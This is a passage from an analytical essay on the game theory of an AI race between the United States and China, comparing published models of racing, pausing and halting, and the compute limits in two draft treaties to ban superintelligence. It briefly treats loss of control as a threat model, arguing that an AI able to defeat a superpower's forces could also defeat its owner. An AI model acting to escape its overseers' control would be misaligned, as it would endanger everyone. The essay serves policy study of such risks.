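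In the table's 10 percent column, *a* is 0.9 (the difference between −2 and −2.9) and *b* is 1.1, so each side has to be at least 45 percent sure that the other has stopped. The next table gives the required confidence for three values of *D*, still with *q* at 10 percent and *V* at 1. The last column is for a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction.

| How bad extinction is (*D*) | Confidence needed if *L* = 1 | Confidence needed if *L* = *D* |
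| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 45% | 90% |
| 100 | 9% | 83% |

In the middle column, where extinction is 100 times as bad as victory is good, a government should halt even if it thinks its rival is probably cheating, because the chance of preventing a catastrophe by stopping is worth more than the chance of winning. That advantage almost disappears in the last column, where a government considers defeat as bad as death. Such a government still wants to keep the agreement if the other side does, but it needs strong evidence of the other side's compliance before it will risk stopping alone. How much evidence inspectors and satellites could supply is a separate question. A treaty's prospects depend heavily on which column describes real leaders.

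### What the assumptions behind racing imply

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that states face a trust dilemma, but they use a different argument. They accept two assumptions that advocates of racing rely on. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well informed and rational and care most about their own survival, a view of international politics called defensive realism. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is dangerous at every stage.

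A race could lead to war before anyone wins it, because a country about to gain a decisive advantage gives its rivals a reason to attack its data centres and chip factories. It might try to hide the project, but power use, construction and supply chains would be hard to conceal. If rivals can steal the technology, they keep pace and the country gains little from racing, but if they can't, they have more reason to use force.

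A country that avoids war still has to control what it builds. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate *q*, but they argue that it is larger if AI can provide a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the threat coming and catch up or intervene, so only a sudden jump could leave them helpless. Such a jump would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. And an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. Someone who expects AI to provide a decisive advantage therefore cannot consistently expect an accident to be minor.

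Even a controlled superintelligence might not give citizens what the race was supposed to win for them, because the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country. For example, an American project launched to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman infer that both powers would prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The order in their table has to be reversed to match their text. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above about 11 percent.

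The simple game shows why their argument works against people who want to race purely for defence. Once its rival has halted, a state that seeks only security faces no threat and gains almost nothing by building, so *V* is close to zero. The threshold V/(V + D) is then close to zero too, and even a small chance of catastrophe makes the state keep its word.

Their claim about verification is weaker. They say that checks "could be far from perfect" because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. That is true if the race is bad mainly because it might cause a catastrophe. But they also assume that a survival-minded state considers falling under a rival's complete power as bad as extinction, which raises the gain from joining a race. If *V* is zero and *L* equals *D*, the required confidence becomes (1 − q)/(1 + q). It is 82 percent if *q* is 10 percent and 98 percent if *q* is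 1 percent, however bad extinction is.

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples has the same consequence. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, with results it considers equally bad, so it builds. To change that decision, a treaty would have to make the United States more than 90 percent sure that China will not build one.

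### Whether leaders would rather die than lose

The evidence on how leaders weigh defeat is thin and mixed. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, faced a similar choice when his colleagues wondered whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his later recollection that he would rather have accepted Nazi slavery than run a chance of ending mankind. The scientists went ahead after calculating that the chance was very small, so the episode is not evidence of what they or their government would have done if the chance had been 10 percent.

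The Cold War produced the opposite slogan, "Better dead than Red". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning by AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

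For most citizens the two outcomes are very different. Countries have lost wars and even their independence while most of their people survived, and a reader of the LessWrong post suggested that a victorious rival would probably leave the losers alive and share many of their values. Rulers have more to fear from defeat, since a conqueror who spares the population may still remove the government. If governments decide as their citizens would, the *L* = 1 column is a better guide, though it is probably too optimistic for a leader who expects to lose everything.

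### How a race adds to the danger

In the simple game, *q* is the same whether one state builds or two. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect a race to raise it. Competitors have less time to work on safety and divert money and staff from it. They keep secrets, which hampers public debate and makes it harder to cooperate on safety research. A developer may finish first because it was the least cautious. Losing control is one part of what Rendall and colleagues call the triple risk of a race, along with losing to the rival and provoking a war.

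This can change the game in the treaty's favour. Suppose again that *V* and *L* are 1, *D* is 20 and a rival building alone runs a risk of 10 percent. A state gains 0.9 by joining in but loses 0.2 for each percentage point it adds to the risk. If its entry adds more than 4.5 points, it does better to stay out, even while the rival builds. The rival then has no reason to continue, because building alone at a 10 percent risk is worth −1.1. Mutual racing stops being an equilibrium, and the states hardly need to trust each other.

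A race could easily add that much. If each project had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, two projects would have a combined chance of 19 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* avoids this added risk by assuming that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. Its author accepted in the comments that if a loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, halting could be the best choice whatever the rival does. For leaders who equate defeat with death, *L* is 20, and they would still join the race unless doing so made catastrophe certain.

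But to the extent that the danger comes from haste, a state that secretly builds while its rival keeps the treaty faces less of it, because it has no competitor to beat and can take more care than it could in a race. Aschenbrenner's own argument for a lead is that two years of margin would be far safer than two months. A state deciding whether to cheat would therefore weigh the risk of an unhurried project, which may fall below the threshold even if an open race would be extremely dangerous. However, a secret project still has a reason to hurry, because it has to finish before anyone discovers it.

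The chance of war also discourages cheating. Suppose a lone builder faced a 10 percent chance of an attack that would end its project and inflict a loss of 5 on the same scale. With *V* at 1 and *D* at 20, the minimum risk of catastrophe at which it would keep the treaty falls from 4.8 percent to 2.1 percent. Rendall and colleagues doubt that such an attack is likely at present, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over software research that looks harmless. But they say a government might still attack if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

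This is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. He also assumes that an American government with a monopoly on superintelligence would care about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

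They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. If they are right, an American sprint to win the race could start one. But China's restraint would not show that it wants a treaty, because a government can decline to race and still be unwilling to sign a binding halt.

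A person can be hawkish about China and still want to avoid a race to superintelligence. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) said that America would out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He thought a deal with Beijing might be possible if each side could verify it. Katzke and Futerman likewise distinguish a project to build superintelligence from a general lead in technology, which they think the United States can pursue.

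### How large the prize is

The result V/(V + D) is only as reliable as the estimate of *V*. Jones's limits on acceptable risk can be used to estimate it, because they are the same threshold calculated for a society with no rival. With γ at 2, his limit of 7.1 percent for unlimited consumption implies that extinction is about 13 times as bad as that prize is good. His limit of 29 percent for faster growth and a halved death rate lowers the ratio to about 2.5. At a 10 percent risk, a government that uses Jones's limits would therefore keep a treaty if cheating brought only wealth, but break it if cheating brought much longer lives.

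Bostrom's limit of 97 percent is worse for the treaty because it makes the prize 34 times as large as the loss. With a prize that large, the race is a prisoner's dilemma at almost any level of risk that researchers propose. The medical benefits of superintelligence may therefore undermine a halt more than the military benefits do, at least for a government that values every added year of life equally.

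Readers of the LessWrong post raised both possibilities. One observed that *V* could exceed *D* for someone who hoped to shape the whole future of the universe, and that a leader might hope to escape death from aging. One reply was that government decision-makers do not think about life extension, and the response was that they will start to at about the time they start to take extinction seriously. That seems right, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible. A campaign that convinces leaders of the danger could therefore also convince them of what they could gain.

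But medical knowledge is easier to share than military power. If the winner's discoveries also helped its rival, losing would be less bad and *L* would be smaller. In the extreme case, *L* would be zero. With *V* at 1 and *D* at 20, both states would then rather race together than halt together if the risk were below 2.4 percent, so they would have no use for a treaty. Between 2.4 and 4.8 percent they would want a treaty but be tempted to cheat, and above 4.8 percent they would want one and keep it.

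The two states may also want different things. Aschenbrenner feared that authoritarian governments would use superintelligence for conquest. If one state valued victory at 10 and its rival at 1, with *D* at 20 for both, their thresholds would be 33 percent and 4.8 percent. A mutual halt is an equilibrium only if the risk exceeds both thresholds. Katzke and Futerman's defensive state could therefore want a treaty, comply with it, and still be right to expect an ambitious rival to cheat.

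The game sets the value of a halt at zero, but a halt may have harms that this leaves out. According to thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the policy writer Dean Ball objected to the 2025 Statement partly because of how bad the global coordination needed to enforce a ban would be. Suppose victory is worth 1 to each state, extinction is worth -20, and living under the treaty is worth -0.5 instead of zero. The threshold would then rise from 4.8 to 7.1 percent. That is a moderate change, but a government that saw a world authority as a step towards tyranny would give the treaty a much lower value.

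### Whether the risk depends on the builder

Governments are likely to think their own scientists more careful than their rival's, and a state deciding whether to cheat looks only at the risk of its own project. Suppose Washington and Beijing each put the risk at 3 percent for its own project and 30 percent for the other's. If the threshold for cheating is 4.8 percent, both would cheat, although each thought the other's project extremely dangerous.

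Milder mistrust also makes a halt harder to sustain. With *V* and *L* at 1 and *D* at 20, a state that sees a 10 percent risk in both projects will stop only if it is at least 45 percent sure that its rival has stopped. If it thinks the risk from its rival's project is 20 percent, it has to be 63 percent sure, because it now has a safety reason to finish first as well as a military one. For a treaty to hold, each government has to believe that its own project would be too dangerous, but they do not need to agree on a single value of *q*.

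Sharing safety research could narrow these differences. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has an incentive to pass on what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues consider this kind of cooperation more feasible than restricting AI's capabilities, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

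However, successful shared research could make a moratorium harder to sustain. If it cut the risk from 10 percent to 4 percent in the game above, a state that was certain its rival had stopped would gain 0.16 by building, while each side would still lose 0.8 in a race. The safer superintelligence becomes, the more a treaty has to rely on penalties for cheating or on an agreement between the two powers to build it together.

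## Unequal rivals, uncertain odds and a race that lasts years

The game in the last section treats the two powers as equals that choose only once. In reality, one of them is ahead, neither knows how hard superintelligence is to build, and both can change course for years before anyone succeeds. Researchers have added these complications to the game a few at a time. Their results suggest that a treaty's stability depends less on who is ahead than on how fast each side can respond if the other cheats.

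### A race in which safety costs speed

This line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each team in their model has a fixed level of capability and chooses how careful to be. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety then determines the chance of a disaster. A team that takes less care is more likely to win, so its rivals have a reason to take less care too.

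In the model, every team gets a payoff of zero if there is a disaster, and a team that loses to a bitter enemy also gets zero. The model therefore leaves out the governments most likely to sign a treaty, which are those that would much rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

### The KU Leuven model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* by allowing a catastrophe to be far worse than defeat. Their paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Most of its authors are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence.

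Two states each choose whether to race or to pause. What each choice is worth depends on five quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead of the laggard. It is zero if they are level.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe win by its rival is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both states pay it, whoever caused it.
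- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, the more capable state almost always wins. When it is high, the result is closer to a coin toss.
- *s* is the chance that a state's superintelligence turns out safe if that state wins. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

A state's expected utility is then

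EU = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s′ is the rival's level of safety. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost equal to 1 − *s*, which has the same effect as adding 0.15 to its capability.

Suppose the two states are level, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but winning is worth only 0.85 − 0.15*C*. The expected value of racing, 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), falls below 0.5 when *C* reaches 1.59, and a mutual pause is stable from that point on. But a state that expects its rival to race will race as well until *C* reaches 8.86, so between those two values the states face a trust dilemma.

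| Two equal states | Mutual pause is stable from | A state pauses even if its rival races from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* = 1.59 | *C* = 8.86 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* = 0.81 | *C* = 5.91 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* = 0.76 | *C* = 2.16 |

A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, because losing does less harm. More uncertainty also helps, because racing improves a state's chance of winning by less. With σ at 0.2, a state that races alone wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82 percent, while running the same 15 percent risk.

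The scale makes these values of *C* look smaller than they are. When *W* is 1, total defeat is worth 0, so a *C* of 1.59 means that the gap between defeat and catastrophe is 1.59 times the gap between defeat and victory. A leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a *C* of zero and races in all three rows.

### What a lead changes

The general formulas apply to unequal states too. Let *R* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − s)/σ. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

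C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1

and pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × R − 1

Each formula gives one threshold for the leader and one for the laggard, four in all. The leader's thresholds are lower because its rival is less likely to win.

With Δ at 0.2, σ at 0.1 and *W* at 1, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both pause. The leader will pause whatever the laggard does if *C* is at least 1.35, but the laggard will not pause until *C* reaches 3.56. If *C* is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and its expected utility from 0.12 to 0.21, despite the danger. If the leader raced too, its expected utility would fall from 0.51 to 0.45, because it would be risking a catastrophe to improve its odds in a race it will probably win anyway.

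The model therefore has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony (both pause), Preemption (both race), Trust (either of those is stable) and Subversion (the leader pauses and the laggard races). For a treaty between the United States and China, Subversion would mean that China, as the laggard, was the one reluctant to pause.

### A pause that someone still wins

That conclusion depends on how the model defines a pause. When both states pause, one of them still wins and builds a perfectly safe superintelligence, so the model compares careful building with hasty building. Under a moratorium nobody would build superintelligence at all, which changes the results considerably.

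To put a true halt into the same formula, suppose that it is worth 0.5 to each state, halfway between victory and total defeat, and that *W* is 1. If one state cheats while the other halts, the cheater has no competitor, so it is certain to win and gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*, while the state that halted is certain to lose.

| Two equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | Pause, as in the KU Leuven model | True halt |
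| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a lone racer wins | 82% | 100% |
| Mutual restraint is stable from | *C* = 1.59 | *C* = 2.33 |
| A state holds back even if its rival races from | *C* = 8.86 | Never |

The true halt is harder to sustain in both respects. In the KU Leuven model, a careful state can prevent a catastrophe by winning, so if *C* is high enough it stays careful whatever its rival does. A state that has stopped cannot win, so it cannot prevent a catastrophe. Safe Harmony and Subversion both disappear, leaving only a race or a trust dilemma. As in the simpler game, the result also depends on how much governments value the halt. If they value it at 0.7, they keep it once *C* reaches 1, but at 0.3 *C* must reach 3.67.

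A lead also matters much less. The threshold of 2.33 does not depend on Δ or σ, because a lone builder wins however far behind it starts. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches the same result in its simpler game. The reluctant party also changes, from the laggard to the leader. In the KU Leuven model, the laggard has little reason to accept a mutual pause, which leaves it with a 12 percent chance of winning. A true halt spares it a race it would probably lose. The leader is the one giving something up, and with the same lead as before, it prefers an open race to a halt if *C* is below 1.66. On this reading, Washington would be harder to persuade than Beijing, at least while the United States is ahead.

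Once both have signed, the laggard could still be more tempted to cheat than the leader if the leader's halt gives it time to catch up. But the laggard would need longer to finish a secret project, which increases the risk that the leader notices and resumes development. A model in which both sides choose only once cannot represent this trade-off.

### The other assumptions

The model uses one number, *s*, for both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains by it, so a state that takes a 30 percent risk gets twice the boost of one that takes a 15 percent risk. For equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, doubling the risk from 15 to 30 percent raises the *C* at which a state pauses against a racing rival from 8.86 to about 21. Pausing becomes less attractive even though the race is more dangerous, because the rival gains so much more speed from the extra risk.

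The link also makes the model too optimistic when the risk is small. In the model, a mutual pause is stable at a 5 percent risk once *C* reaches 2.93. If racing gave the same boost as before but carried only a 5 percent risk, *C* would have to reach 6.77. Nobody knows how much speed a government would gain by cutting safety work, and that gain may have little to do with how dangerous superintelligence is in itself.

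The 15 percent figure is a judgement, not calculated from other estimates, but it is reasonable given those that Roussel and colleagues mention. They cite median forecasts of around 5 percent for extinction, an older survey with a 31 percent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes, and a finding that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster. The assumption that a careful winner runs no risk is harder to defend, since nobody has shown how to make a superintelligence safe, even if it is developed slowly.

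σ measures luck in the race. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so one of them always builds it. Doubt about whether anyone can succeed would reduce the prize for cheating and the danger of cheating in the same proportion, so it would not change the threshold for a true halt.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards the region where a pause is rational, because the *C* they perceive is rising. Their evidence is a series of open letters, opinion polls and government summits, mostly from 2023 and 2024. But the model measures *C* relative to the value of a safe win, and belief in superintelligence may raise that value too. The group's more cautious companion essay, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), concedes that current investment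 and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing, and that the model does not predict a pause. The formal result is enough to rebut the claim that a moratorium can never be in a state's interest.

### Why RAND is gloomier

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), three researchers at the American think tank RAND, built a similar game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* but emphasised the opposite result. Two countries each choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, called *K* here, which covers misuse and war as well as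 loss of control.

Accelerating while the other country does not raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > K

and in a trust dilemma if *K* is larger. If being first is worth 1 more than being second and *x* is 18 percent, the dividing line is a *K* of 0.32.

Mutual caution is stable here under the same condition as in the KU Leuven model. When *C* is 1.59, racing raises a state's chance of winning by 0.32. The expected loss from the added risk, including the victory that a catastrophe would spoil, is also 0.32.

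The two models differ on what happens if the rival is already racing. In RAND's game, both countries incur *K* as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful one finishes first. A country that holds back therefore doesn't avoid *K* and is more likely to lose, so mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium, however large the risk. In the KU Leuven model, the danger comes only from the winner, so a careful state can reduce it by winning. RAND's assumption suits dangers that the race itself can cause, such as war, while the KU Leuven assumption suits loss of control, provided that the first superintelligence prevents any later one. The models give the same result again if a state halts completely, because a state that has stopped cannot reduce the danger from its rival.

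The remaining disagreement is about the present. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until governments share an understanding of the danger and have ways to coordinate. Roussel and colleagues stress that this could change, perhaps soon. Both groups think the incentives would change if governments saw the risk differently, and RAND adds that to cooperate, each country would also need reliable ways to verify what the other is doing. In RAND's game somebody always builds AGI, so its baseline option is not a halt either.

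### Earnings along the way

Abraham and colleagues also let the race continue over many rounds. In each round there is some chance, *h*, that AGI arrives. Until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. If each country chooses its pace once and sticks to it, mutual caution is stable when

K > (0.5 − x)(A − B) + e(1 − h)/h

where *e* is what a country earns in each round by accelerating alone, over and above what it would earn if both were cautious. The fraction (1 − h)/h is the average number of rounds before the one in which AGI arrives. If *h* is 10 percent, there are nine.

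With the earlier numbers, an *e* of 0.05 raises the required *K* from 0.32 to 0.77. If fast development is slightly less profitable in the meantime, with an *e* of −0.02, the required *K* falls to 0.14. The longer the race, the more these ordinary earnings count. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away may therefore reject a halt for commercial reasons, even if it would refuse to take the final step. A treaty that still allowed profitable, less dangerous AI would reduce *e* and weaken this reason to refuse.

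Countries can also respond to each other as they go. Both might stay cautious until either accelerates, and then both accelerate for good, which game theorists call a grim trigger strategy. A cheat then has a head start for only one round before it faces an open race with all of its dangers. If interim earnings do not differ and *h* is 10 percent, the *K* needed to deter cheating falls from 0.32 to 0.032. This tenfold drop is the strongest argument in these models that time favours a treaty. It depends on each country discovering cheating within a round. If a secret project could run until AGI arrived, the other country would never respond, and the requirement would return to 0.32.

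The threat to punish a cheat by starting a dangerous race also has to be believable. In RAND's game it is, because racing, though it looks self-destructive, is the best response to a rival that is accelerating anyway.

### A race already under way

Time looks much less helpful in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which David Tan, a finance researcher, models when each of two rivals will deploy AGI if the winner takes nearly everything. Each deploys as early as it would if there were no danger, however bad the possible disaster. If the leader's AI destroys the world, the follower dies too, so waiting protects nobody. The loss from the disaster is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy this early at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows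 as the disaster gets worse.

Tan contrasts this with RAND's static game, in which countries choose before the race has begun. He starts with the race in progress and treats the rival's acceleration as given. The disaster cancels out of the player's decision because holding back cannot prevent it. A treaty is meant to change that by making one side's restraint depend on the other's, so Tan's result is better evidence that neither power will stop alone than that both would refuse to stop together. It also casts doubt on the hope that a frightening accident will end the race without an agreement. Tan argues that countries would still have a reason to race after a disaster short of extinction, because the prize for winning would remain.

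One of his remedies is to guarantee the loser a large enough share of the benefits that neither side would need to go first. This agrees with the KU Leuven model, where cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the *C* needed for a stable pause. But the guarantee would have to hold even after one side gained a decisive military advantage over the other, and it is hard to see who would enforce it then.

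A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that repetition can increase instability. It models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike all add to the instability. Prospects improve only when Root includes existential and other systemic risks that accumulate over time, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate against the spread of the technology. A long race therefore doesn't stabilize the rivalry by itself, but it helps in the grim trigger case because each side has something to lose in later rounds and can see what the other is doing.

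### Slowing down together

States could also slow down without stopping. After the AI companies called for pacing in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examined in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) whether rivals would keep to it without a regulator. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, while safety research advances independently at a steady rate. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

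In a worked example of the model, a year of development at full speed adds about 10 percent to a country's own income and takes about 5 percent from its rival's. Safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, and going past the safe level brings a constant yearly risk of disaster.

- If the risk is below 2.5 percent a year, pacing cannot last. By racing together instead of pacing together, the countries gain 2.5 points of growth a year, which is half of the difference between 10 and 5.
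- Between 2.5 and 5 percent, pacing and racing are both equilibria, as in a trust dilemma.
- Above 5 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but an endless race is not. A country that slows down alone gives up 5 points of growth a year, and avoiding the danger is worth more than that.

These thresholds fall to 1 and 2 percent if safety research moves at 80 percent of top speed, because pacing then reduces growth only slightly. If safety research hardly moves, they rise to about 5 and 10 percent. Pacing is then practically a halt, which is the hardest version to sustain. But the model counts only lost income. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would accept pacing at lower levels of risk.

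In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to slow down first. It waits at the safe level while the laggard catches up, and then they advance together. Waiting is worthwhile only if the laggard will slow down when it draws level. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows for a rival that never will earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That small loss is enough to keep the race going. If AI is already far beyond the safe level, the leader does not wait at all, because existing systems stay dangerous during a pause in this model, and a long wait for safety research to catch up would be costly and still risky. Countries that put off an agreement could therefore find that it no longer suits the leader.

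Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each side learns of the other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a country that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the same worked case, if the danger is 3 percent a year and the countries discount future income at 6 percent a year, the paper's formula implies that pacing survives only if the delay is shorter than about six years. That limit depends on slow growth. If every rate were ten times as high, as might happen near superintelligence, the limit would be about seven months. When the danger is above the upper threshold, pacing can survive any delay.

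### Waiting for the other to stop

A moratorium requires more than pacing does, because both sides have to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies that decision. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart but keeps earning from what it has already built, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, the race ends at the point where a firm would not want to go further even if its rival stood still. Either firm can then stop, confident that the other will see it and stop too.

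If firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing, a firm that stops may be left behind while its rival continues for a long time. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Faster monitoring removes that equilibrium, but each firm would still rather stop second, so AI development goes somewhat too far while each waits for the other to stop.

The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts the other to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that the other is a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. With moderate trust, both could stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

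In the middle of this range, better monitoring can undermine an agreement to stop at once. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for that confirmation, so neither wants to go first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. A treaty with a common start date would not remove the temptation to wait, because each government could keep its laboratories running past the deadline until it had proof that the other's were idle.

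## What a treaty would forbid, and until when

The two governments have to agree on what counts as an idle laboratory before either can prove that its own laboratories are idle. A promise not to build superintelligence doesn't settle this, because nobody can examine a half-trained AI system and tell whether it will become superintelligent. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and an inspector could confirm that a system met this definition only when it was too late to matter.

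Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Their draft therefore bans superintelligence in its first article and regulates things inspectors may be able to recognise, mainly computation, chips and research. It treats any unauthorised development beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so other governments don't have to prove intent.

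Arms control treaties have often set numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for argument than a ban on "large" tests would have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what navies already had, so the signatories had to scrap dozens of ships.

### Limits on computation

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, which adjust the parameters that determine its behaviour. The number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be. Scher and colleagues set their top limit at 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. Miotti's 2023 draft uses the same number, though the two drafts differ in most other respects.

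| | Scher and colleagues (2025) | Miotti (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on new training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Training that needs permission or safeguards | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, with foreign inspectors' approval | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, under national rules |
| Existing models above the limit | Legal to use, with a cap on further training | Illegal to possess or use |
| Limits on research into better algorithms | Yes | No |
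| Notice before a state can leave | 12 months | 6 months |

Under the 2025 draft, a developer planning a run in the middle band must submit its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only training methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of a finished model. This cap covers all further training of models that predate the agreement.

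These limits are low. About 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, according to MIRI's summary, so the treaty would stop any new model trained with even a tenth of GPT-4's computation. About 390 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month, on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, leaving some room for better algorithms, but they describe all their figures as guesses.

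The unit of computation also needs careful drafting. Computers can do arithmetic faster at lower precision, using fewer digits per number. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a developer could argue that a model trained with 8-bit arithmetic had used hardly any FLOP. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

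Miotti's draft also bans human-level AI, however much computation it uses, and defines it as AI that matches humans at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Lawyers could plausibly argue either way about whether the frontier models of late 2026 already meet that definition, so both drafts also need a numerical threshold.

### One model under both drafts

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. The model was close to the state of the art in August 2025, and its training compute was about three times the limit in both drafts.

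| Activity | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training an equivalent from scratch | Banned | Banned |
| Running a copy on 16 H100s or fewer | Free | Banned |
| Running copies in a large data centre | Legal in a monitored facility | Banned |
| Further training of up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Banned |
| Further training of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Further training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Banned |
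| Training a new model a tenth of the size | Needs approval | Legal with national safeguards |

Under the 2025 draft, companies could keep selling access to DeepSeek-V3, but nobody could train a successor. The draft caps further training at about 3 percent of the computation originally used to train the model, which is enough to adapt it to a new job. The cap applies to each run, so a final text would need a rule for adding up several runs on the same model.

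Under Miotti's draft, everyone who had downloaded the model would have to delete it. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could enforce such a rule. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and the files for many of them are already public. They would instead aim only to prevent large improvements to those models.

### Chips and research

A cap on computation would not work if developers could train in secret, so the 2025 draft also covers hardware. Within 120 days, each state must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility and register the chips. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners keep their property and can use it for permitted work, such as running existing models.

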